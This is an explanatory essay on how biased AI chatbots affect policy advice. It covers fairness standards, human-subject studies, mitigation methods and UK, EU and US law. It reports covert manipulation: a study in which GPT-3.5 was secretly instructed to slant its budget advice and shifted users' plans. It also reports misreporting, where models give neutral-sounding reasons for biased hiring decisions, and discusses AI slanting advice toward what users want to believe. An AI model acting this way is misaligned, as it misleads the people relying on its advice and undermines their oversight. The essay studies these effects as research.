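Nearly all these experiments count any difference in how a model treats the sexes as bias. That standard makes sense for two equally qualified job applicants, but people also judge advice by other standards.

*Equal treatment*, which Rozado calls individual fairness, requires the same answer whatever the person's group. *Attention to unequal starting points* allows or requires different treatment where groups face different obstacles, so that their results become more equal. *Statistical accuracy* requires a model's answers to match the world as it is. If 4 per cent of the people in American building trades are women, about 4 per cent of the tradespeople in a model's stories should be women.

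These standards can conflict even when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose half the applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only a fifth in another. In both groups, a model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. Out of 100 applicants from each group, it approves 50 in the first, of whom 40 repay, and 32 in the second, of whom 16 repay.

Equally reliable people had the same chance of approval, yet the second group gets fewer loans and more of its borrowers default. Approving more of its applicants would lead to more defaults, and approving fewer would turn away more people who would have repaid. Rozado argues that, because of conflicts like this, designers have to choose between standards and should say which one they chose.

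#### Two equal candidates ask about salary

If a man and a woman with the same experience ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job, equal treatment means giving them both the same figure.

The woman needs an accurate figure for the job, which is the same for both candidates. A lower figure for her could be defended as statistically accurate, since Gerszberg and colleagues cite an average of 84 cents earned by American women in full-time work for every dollar men earn. A model that applied this to a job worth $100,000 would tell her to ask for $84,000. But the average covers people in different jobs, so it is a poor guide to what this job pays. If she followed the advice, her lower salary would also become part of the statistics used for later answers.

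In this case, the best answer ignores sex and advises both candidates to base their request on the market rate, not on their current pay. This would help anyone whose last employer paid too little, including a man. A model that considered the candidates' starting points could suggest a higher figure for the woman to make up for past underpayment, but it has no information about whether she was underpaid.

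#### A minister asks about building sites

If a minister asks a model how to improve conditions for construction workers, a test of equal treatment that swaps names or pronouns has nothing to swap, so advice that never mentions women passes. A policy can also treat everyone identically and still fail some people. For example, a site might give every worker the same harness when it fits only the men.

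Statistical accuracy is little better for women. If a brief divided eight points among groups according to their share of American tradespeople, women, at 4 per cent, would get about a third of a point, which in practice probably means none. Immigrants, at one in three, would get two or three points. The brief would therefore include language training and leave out harnesses that fit women. Accurate statistics are still essential, because the minister needs to know how many people each problem affects and how badly.

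Attention to starting points works best here, because the adviser then asks whose needs the usual measures fail to meet. That means raising protective equipment, toilets and pregnancy even though the minister's question didn't mention sex. The same approach applies to men, who suffer most of the deaths at work.

#### When should a model mention the group?

Always ignoring the group would not work in both cases, because sex changes what a good answer would be in only one of them. It does not change what a job is worth, but it can change which harness will hold a worker safely. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make a related point with the American military draft. The draft applies to men but not women, so a model that did not distinguish between them would give a wrong answer.

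People will still disagree about what is relevant. Childcare is a harder case than harnesses, because a policy that treats it as a women's issue may help keep it one. One safeguard is to rely on documented needs rather than assumed preferences. For example, a brief can report a lack of childcare before early shifts without claiming that women want shorter hours. A model could also overcorrect by learning to mention women in every brief, even on problems that affect everyone alike.

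Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when a good answer depends on recognising a difference between groups. Training a model to disregard sex might therefore fix its salary advice but make its advice about building sites worse, so developers need to test both kinds of advice.

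## Do officials and the public follow biased advice?

A biased answer from a chatbot changes policy only if someone acts on it. The official who asked for it might spot the bias, as might a colleague checking the draft, the minister reading it, or the groups the government consults. These checks matter more as more policymakers use AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27 per cent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025.

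Readers notice a false or offensive statement more easily than an omission. Suppose three people read a brief, and each has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a false claim but only a 10 per cent chance of noticing that the brief leaves out women. All three would miss the false claim 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³) and the omission 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The 70 and 10 per cent figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the readers think independently, whereas readers who share assumptions would miss more.

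Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on automated systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. It also cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An official may therefore worry more about repeating a chatbot's mistake than about failing to add what it left out.

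Later readers also know less about where a text came from. A minister sees the finished brief, but not the question the official typed into the chatbot. AlgorithmWatch warns that answers may pass up the hierarchy without anyone asking why some principles received more weight than others. If the official used an unapproved tool, colleagues may not even know that a chatbot was involved. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) also found that civil servants often use such tools.

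### How far do people follow a biased system?

In a large experiment on race, people almost exactly copied a system's moderate bias. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US screened CVs for 16 jobs, including construction manager. In each scenario, they had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth man was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

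The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. Moderately biased recommendations either favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had, or reversed that preference. Severely biased recommendations backed both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, taken from an analysis of 1,526 scenarios across all jobs.

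| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards minority candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards minority candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted only the most blatant bias, and only slightly. But the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation did not mean choosing a worse candidate. Each person saw only one scenario at each level of bias, which is too few to reveal a pattern. An official with evidence against a recommendation might resist it more.

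The experiment closest to policy advice is in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In it, 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, acted as mayor and divided a city budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their plan with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was either neutral or secretly instructed to take a liberal or conservative line, before submitting a final plan.

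Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the city's money by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

Participants also gave their opinions on obscure subjects before and after a conversation with the model. On subjects that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high with the conservative version as with the neutral one, for Democrats and Republicans alike. The liberal version had no more effect on these subjects than the neutral version, which moved both groups to the left even though nobody had told it to shift opinion.

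The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. For example, the conservative version talked more about security. This resembles omission more than falsehood, because a mayor could check every sentence about veterans and still not hear the case for schools. However, the hidden instructions probably made the bias stronger and more consistent than a stereotype learned from training text would be. Fisher and colleagues also measured only the immediate effect.

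A biased system can also change how people judge when they have no recommendation in front of them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants saw 12 faces for half a second, judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of an image-recognition program that labelled groups sad too often. Before they had seen any of the program's answers, they called 49.9 per cent of the groups sad, and half really were. By the last of six rounds, their first answers were "sad" 61.4 per cent of the time.

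Another of the experiments, with 100 people, tested a social stereotype. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. This group chose white men 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The experiment shows that brief exposure to skewed images of a profession can change who people think is likely to work in it, but it did not test text or how long the effect lasts.

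### What weakens the effect?

Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54 per cent of those who used a biased version of the model recognised the bias, but it influenced them about as much as the others. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in some tests, but the evidence is weak. The clearest result came from Democrats on conservative topics, and people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

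Wilson and colleagues found that even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were partly influenced by them. When severely biased recommendations favoured minority candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

Completing an implicit association test before the screening looked more promising. It increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by up to 13 per cent. But none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant, so the remedy needs further study before it can be considered established.

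Warning people that advice may be discriminatory does not always make them less likely to follow it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some received advice from a program that used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others received advice from a program that ignored both traits. The professionals followed the two programs equally often.

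Gaudeul and colleagues elsewhere put that rate at 55 per cent. Someone who ignored the advice would match it about half the time, because each choice was between two applicants, so these professionals showed little deference to it. More troubling, the warning made no difference. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion bears on the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight as a protection against such risks.

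### Evidence from public servants

No published experiment seems to have given civil servants or elected politicians a biased language model and asked them to make policy. The most similar studies used other kinds of algorithm, and their results are more encouraging than those of studies on the general public.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither the public (605 people in the first experiment and 904 in the second) nor 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert. Members of the public, but not the civil servants, were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

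The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over the tax authorities' use of an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials may already have differed from the public before it.

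Training may also offer protection. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with similar members of the public from a nine-country sample. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. They had studied military decision-making and AI, but the comparison cannot prove that their education caused the difference.

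Experienced officials also use some machine advice selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A policy brief has no such score to help officials decide which parts to check.

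### Are human advisers any better?

Human advisers overlook people too. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes research in which hiring managers paid less attention to applications with Roma-sounding names, and another study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. An adviser who barely reads about someone can overlook that person's needs without saying anything false or hostile.

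Before they saw any advice, 51 per cent of the professionals in the Italian and German experiment said they preferred male applicants and 60 per cent said they preferred Germans, though professionals in each country tended to favour applicants from their own country. The program that ignored sex and nationality reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, because the professionals overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

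By contrast, Wilson and colleagues' participants treated white and minority candidates about equally when they had no AI recommendations, so the biased system created the problem in that task. Whether a model makes decisions more biased depends on whom it advises as well as on its own bias.

Glickman and Sharot compared human and machine influence directly. People who learned the faces task from other people's slightly biased answers did not exaggerate the bias, but the program did. Its training answers were "sad" 53 per cent of the time, and it gave that answer 65 per cent of the time. The exaggeration came from inconsistency in the human answers. When the researchers trained the program on accurate labels with the same small slant towards "sad", it copied the slant without enlarging it.

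People also changed their answer more often when the program disagreed with them (32.7 per cent of cases) than when another person did (11.3 per cent). When the researchers labelled the human answers as an AI's, the second figure rose to 31.8 per cent, so much of the difference came from the label.

This is the best evidence here that people treat a machine's answer as neutral or expert, though it concerns the label "AI" rather than fluent writing. The Dutch experiments found no such effect, possibly because their participants had contrary evidence to consider, while people who had glimpsed 12 faces for half a second had little other information. An official new to a subject may also have little other information.

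*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model in which an AI slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the slant can correct for it, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. A wary official could therefore avoid being misled about women's needs but still not learn what they are.

### Many offices using one model

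A single model can spread the same omission across many offices. Suppose ten councils each write a plan for building sites, and each council's adviser has a 60 per cent chance of omitting safety harnesses that fit women. If the advisers work independently, the chance that all ten plans omit the harnesses is about 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰), but it rises to 60 per cent if all ten councils copy one answer from a model that is as likely to omit them as each adviser.

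On average, six councils forget in both cases, but the cases differ in the chance that at least one council gets it right and the others can learn from it. AlgorithmWatch adds that when many officials ask chatbots similar questions, the matching answers can look like independent agreement.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Officials word their questions differently, and a model can give different answers to the same question. Human advisers read the same reports and may have trained together, so their omissions are not independent either.

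Governments do not all use the same model. AlgorithmWatch reports that Britain's Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice has a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Meta's Llama. But using several suppliers helps only if their models have different biases.

Different models sometimes give similarly skewed advice. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from three companies for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 election. For voters with left-leaning views, all five converged on the Communist Party. The Dutch data protection authority similarly found that popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often, according to Tech Policy Press. Models disagree widely on other subjects, such as which homeless households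 should get housing and how much pain relief to prescribe. Nobody seems to have measured how often different models leave the same group out of policy advice.

AlgorithmWatch describes a case in which advice shared by several chatbots may have reached policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs with some strange figures, including high rates for very poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says it cannot prove that officials took the formula from a chatbot. If they did, they used it despite warnings in the chatbots' answers that it was simplistic.

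### What a model can offer that an adviser cannot

Researchers can run an audit experiment on a single model by asking it different versions of the same question. This is difficult with a single human adviser, who would remember the first version. Field experiments with matched CVs can show that employers as a group discriminate, but they provide little evidence about any one manager. A fault in a model, such as an omission, can affect every office that uses it, but if a test finds the fault, the developer can try to correct it for all of them at once.

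There is some evidence that better systems lead to better decisions. Glickman and Sharot asked people to estimate what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After people worked with an accurate program, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased program increased people's bias about as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy, yet they believed the biased one had influenced them less.

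The strongest example from public services is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised field experiment in child protection that gave some workers access to an algorithm when they decided which reports to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29 per cent, and Black children came under less surveillance. The workers also looked more carefully at other information that the algorithm had emphasised. The tool was built for one task and did not write policy advice, but the result shows that adding an algorithm to an official's judgement does not always increase racial inequality.

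Officials can also ask a model which groups' needs a plan has missed, at any hour and without embarrassing a colleague. This is the most direct way to address omissions, but no experiment seems to have measured whether officials who ask write plans that serve more groups, or how many would think to ask.

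## What reduces the effect on policy?

Most remedies for differential treatment hide a person's sex or race from the model, or train the model to disregard them. But to correct omission, someone has to draw the model's attention to the group it left out, so a remedy for either problem can make the other worse.

### Changing the model

The earliest step developers can take is to change the training text. Removing suspect documents had mixed results in the comparison by Yahia and colleagues. Adding text about neglected groups looks more promising. The UK government's guidance on bias in language models, *AI Insights* (updated in March 2026), reports that further training on as few as 30,000 examples from under-represented groups can lower bias scores significantly. It gives no figures for the reduction, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

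A bias score can also improve while the association it is meant to measure remains. *Gender Bias in AI Systems* (Ayata, 2026) describes a method that cut gender stereotypes in word embeddings from 19 to 6 per cent. But Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), which Born and colleagues cite, that such methods hide the bias in embeddings without removing it.

Post-training greatly reduces openly prejudiced answers, but it can overcorrect, and it changes only what raters notice. To reduce omissions, raters would have to reward answers that cover the needs of different groups. In the earlier invented example, four in five plans for building sites left women out. If raters scored the plans that included women 2β higher than the rest, the same formula implies that the share of plans including women would rise from 20 to about 65 per cent. The model might also learn to mention women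 where their sex is irrelevant, so raters would need examples of that mistake too.

A third method edits the model while it runs. As a model processes text, it represents each part as a long list of numbers called an activation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged these activations over invented scenarios about women and about men, and did the same for Black and white people. The difference between two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that separates the groups. The edit is:

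new activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, v·u measures how far it lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose texts about women average 4 on this measure and texts about men average 2. The edit sets this value to 3 for every activation, whoever the text is about, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Karvonen and Marks tested this edit on hiring. Models that looked fair in simple tests became biased once the request included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of women and Black applicants. The edit reduced them to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. It also reduced bias when only a college affiliation hinted at an applicant's race. Scores on a general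 knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 per cent for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for Gemma 3 models.

These are the best measured results of any remedy for differential treatment, but the edit requires access to a model's internal numbers, which a department running an open model would have and an official using ChatGPT would not. The edit might also make omission worse. The general knowledge test did not check whether the edited models could still state that harnesses designed for men can fit women badly. Until someone checks, it would be safer to use the edit for decisions about individuals and switch it off for policy advice.

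### Changing the request

Officials can immediately change their own requests, most easily by adding a sentence that tells the model to be fair. *AI Insights* rates prompting as moderately effective, with little risk to the usefulness of the answers. But when Karvonen and Marks tried four different warnings against bias in their hiring experiment, the gaps still appeared. *AI Insights* also recommends asking the model to explain its reasoning so that people can spot stereotypes. This did not work in the hiring experiment, because the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

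In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can ignore what it has read. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and made eight versions of each with different combinations of race and sex. A ninth version mentioned neither. They measured how far the model's answers to the other eight were from its answer to the ninth in log-odds, or log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". A shift of 1.34 would raise that probability from 50 to 79 per cent.

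| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5 7B, average distance | GPT-4.1, average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly narrowed the average gaps between groups, but all of them moved the answers further from those the model would have given if the person's group had been left out. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men without an instruction and women when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's sex. The distances overstate the practical change, because a model that already gives an answer 99 per cent probability can move several units without changing that answer.

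Removing details that reveal a person's race or sex works better than asking the model to ignore them. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a redacted request to a fresh copy of themselves, which could not be influenced by the details removed. But when told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 used the tool only 24 per cent of the time, and a third of those requests still contained a gendered pronoun. An official or the department's software should therefore remove names and pronouns before the text reaches the model.

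Even then, other clues remain, such as writing style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that requests written in a style more common among women, with more hedges such as "maybe" and more use of "we", received shorter and less sophisticated answers.

Adding relevant facts is also only a partial solution. It worked for bicycle prices in the experiment by Salinas and colleagues, but *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that women and transgender people still received many suggestions to study social policy even when the request stressed their engineering background. This may be because knowing a bicycle's value almost determines how much to offer, whereas an engineering background leaves many courses open.

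A user can also ask for advice twice, once as a woman and once as a man. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) proposes generating both answers and combining them. For salary advice, comparing the two answers would show the user any gap. Born and colleagues suggest that developers could design personalised advice to narrow such gaps, but that remedies still need testing.

#### The construction question, before and after

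Removing personal details does nothing for the question about construction workers, which contains none. Telling the model to be unbiased may even do harm, as Wang, Phan and colleagues found when they measured two abilities:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + needless ones)

Difference awareness fell in nearly every test when three of the larger models were given four standard instructions against bias. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation said, after being instructed, that neither sex was.

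Instructions to pay more attention to differences had the opposite drawback, raising difference awareness but lowering contextual awareness. Suppose 1,000 questions call for a distinction and 1,000 do not. A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 needless ones scores 60 per cent on difference awareness (600 of 1,000) and 75 per cent on contextual awareness (600 of 800). If the instruction raises those counts to 800 and 500, difference awareness rises to 80 per cent (800 of 1,000) but contextual awareness falls to 62 per cent (800 of 1,300).

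A good prompt should therefore name groups and also demand evidence. The original question was:

> How can government improve conditions for construction workers?

A revised version could be:

> How can government improve conditions for construction workers? Consider women, migrants, ethnic minorities, disabled people, the self-employed and people who have left the trade. For each group, list any needs that general measures would not meet, and give the law or evidence behind each. If you find no distinct need, say so. Then name any group missing from this list.

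A model might answer the first prompt by recommending "suitable protective equipment", and the second by recommending that inspectors check whether contractors stock harnesses, gloves and boots that fit women. Both answers are invented, and nobody seems to have compared such prompts on this subject. The supporting evidence is indirect, from earlier experiments which found that models' answers change more when a request states the group explicitly.

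Naming women in the revised prompt could lead to stereotyped suggestions, such as childcare but not pay, and a long list of groups could leave less room in the answer for falls and dust. An official can limit both risks by also asking the original question and comparing the two answers. The last sentence of the prompt helps with groups the official forgot, but the model may leave them out too.

#### Using several models

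*AI Insights* rates "multi-model consensus" as highly effective against bias, though expensive and slow. But keeping only the points that most models agree on can make an omission slightly more likely than using one model. Suppose three models each independently mention women's harnesses in 40 per cent of their answers. At least one will mention them 78 per cent of the time, but two or more will do so only 35 per cent of the time. An official looking for missing needs would do better to keep every point that any model raises, then check each one.

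For decisions about individuals, combining models does not remove a bias they share. Averaging the salaries recommended by the four models that Born and colleagues tested would still produce lower salaries for women.

### What a department can do

Better prompts depend on each official remembering to use them. A department can instead make the check part of its procedure. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose five rules for policymakers:

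- *Control*: decide what the model is for, and stay able to do the work without it.
- *Rigour*: check its output against original sources.
- *Accountability*: make a named person answerable for each decision to which it contributes.
- *Fairness*: identify who or what the model has under-represented, and bring in sources from outside the model.
- *Transparency*: disclose how the work used the model, in more detail when it contributed substance and not just wording.

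The fairness principle is the one meant to catch missing groups, which rigour alone would not reveal. Fourie and colleagues apply it when collecting, interpreting and combining information, and when drafting the policy. For building sites, an official might collect reports from tradeswomen's groups, ask a safety inspector whether the injury figures hide differences between workers, and check that the draft still includes the points from both.

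Fourie and colleagues did not test whether officials who follow the principles write better policy. An official who has never thought about women on building sites may also not notice that the model's answer omits them, so the instruction to use outside sources matters more than the instruction to look for gaps. Transparency helps too, because a minister who knows that a chatbot suggested the list of problems can ask who else contributed to it.

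Consultation lets officials hear directly from the people affected. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) reports that UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, wants governments to draw on women's experience at every stage of developing and using AI. In a UN Women study of 138 countries, only 18 had substantial provisions on gender in their national AI strategies. Consultation takes time, and officials can hear from well-organised groups more easily than from migrant labourers who move between sites. It can also fail if officials ask a model whom to consult, or if they use it to summarise the replies and don't check what it left out.

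#### Testing the tools

*AI Insights* advises teams to match their tests to the risk. A tool that influences decisions, such as loans or medical triage, about people with legally protected characteristics starts at "high". A tool used only internally starts at "low". A tool moves up one level if it gives open-ended answers, covers political topics or produces content about social class. On a plain reading, a chatbot that drafts policy briefs inside a department would be "medium", even though its advice could affect millions of people.

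The tests at that level would probably miss an omission. One is BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored at least 97 per cent on the established fairness tests they used, including BBQ, but rarely reached 75 per cent on their own tests of recognising differences. Another is the "Bias Score", the difference between the numbers of male and female terms in an answer. A plan for building sites that mentions neither men nor women scores zero, a perfect score. *AI Insights* lists incomplete coverage of a group as a harm, however, and at the "high" level it requires tests specific to the subject. A department could use a checklist like the one for construction as such a test.

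Departments also need to repeat these tests, since Born and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the versions they audited. A new version is not always fairer, as the medical test of GPT-5 showed. For the most critical systems, *AI Insights* recommends a bias assessment at every release and a way to return to the previous version.

A useful audit would keep the requests fixed and measure both problems, by swapping names in individual cases and by scoring policy answers against a checklist. Suppose the old version mentioned women's harnesses in 40 per cent of 400 answers, and the new one does so in 30 per cent of 400. The margin of error for the difference is:

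1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/400 + 0.3 × 0.7/400) = 6.6 percentage points

The 10-point drop is larger than the margin of error, so the department would have good reason to keep the old version or change its standard prompt. With 50 answers from each version, the margin would be nearly 19 points, and the same drop would be weak evidence of a real difference.

### What the law requires

#### Britain, the EU and New York

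Britain's public sector equality duty is the legal rule that deals most directly with omission. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Advancing equality includes meeting needs that differ between groups and encouraging people to take part in activities where their group is under-represented. A minister planning to improve building sites must therefore consider women, even if a chatbot's advice leaves them out.

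The duty also applies to the tools that authorities use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to check properly whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's wish to keep its data secret as an excuse. But the duty only governs how authorities make decisions, so a minister who has seriously considered women's equipment may still choose to spend the money on preventing falls.

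The EU's AI Act concentrates on decisions about individuals. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that help decide on jobs, public benefits, asylum claims and the priority of emergency calls. Providers must examine these systems' training data for bias, and people must be able to oversee the results. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after that, a chatbot that only drafts policy briefs will mostly fall outside the category. Ayata concludes that existing rules, including the Act, do too little about gender bias. She contrasts them with advice from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, to make gender equality a principle in its own right rather than part of a general rule on fairness.

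A more specific bill in New York City, first introduced in July 2025, would require an assessment every two years of how certain algorithms used by city agencies affect people of different genders (NYC Council, 2025). Its sponsor, Farah Louis, reintroduced it in January 2026, and NYC Council (2026) lists it as still in committee. The assessment would examine whether a tool's *use* of gender leads to unequal effects, so it might not cover a chatbot that overlooks women because nobody mentioned gender, although the bill would also require consultation with unions, gender experts and affected communities. The council unanimously passed a broader package in November 2025. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reports that the package creates an office to assess the AI tools that city agencies use.

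#### American neutrality rules

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and honest about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

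The order's stated reason is that social agendas make models less accurate. It gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these agendas. Its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, but also concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Critics fear the effect on minorities, and the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

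OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, turned the order into contract terms. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Suppliers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. Paired prompts do not reveal omissions, and users can report a missing need only if they notice it.

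Agencies have since applied the policy differently. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a new contract clause that took effect in October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure factual answers. The government can still test models for bias and ideological content, and suppliers must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The Pentagon stayed closer to the original policy, with guidance on 20 October that provides standard wording for enforcing both principles and calls compliance mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

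#### Where the two kinds of rule conflict

Equality duties are based on the idea that identical treatment can fail people whose needs differ. Neutrality rules are meant to keep governments from buying a model whose maker has secretly decided which groups deserve attention. Under either, a model should not prefer a job applicant because of sex or race, so the two largely overlap on differential treatment.

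The British and American requirements can conflict over what a model may leave out. Suppose a developer trains its model to raise women's needs in every answer about working conditions. This would help British departments meet their equality duty, but an American agency might regard it as a built-in ideological judgement. If the developer sells one model to both governments, its safest commercial choice may be to have the model say less about groups everywhere. This is a prediction, and there is no clear evidence yet that it has happened.

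The American rules leave more room than this suggests. Whether a harness fits is a physical fact, and the US safety regulator's own rule requires equipment to fit, so the truth-seeking principle supports mentioning a poor fit. A claim that the industry is systemically sexist would be easier to challenge. The order also permits judgements that the user requests or can readily see, so the developer does not need to build a hidden preference into the model. An American official can ask directly about women on building sites, and a British department can put its list of groups in a standard prompt that every user can read.
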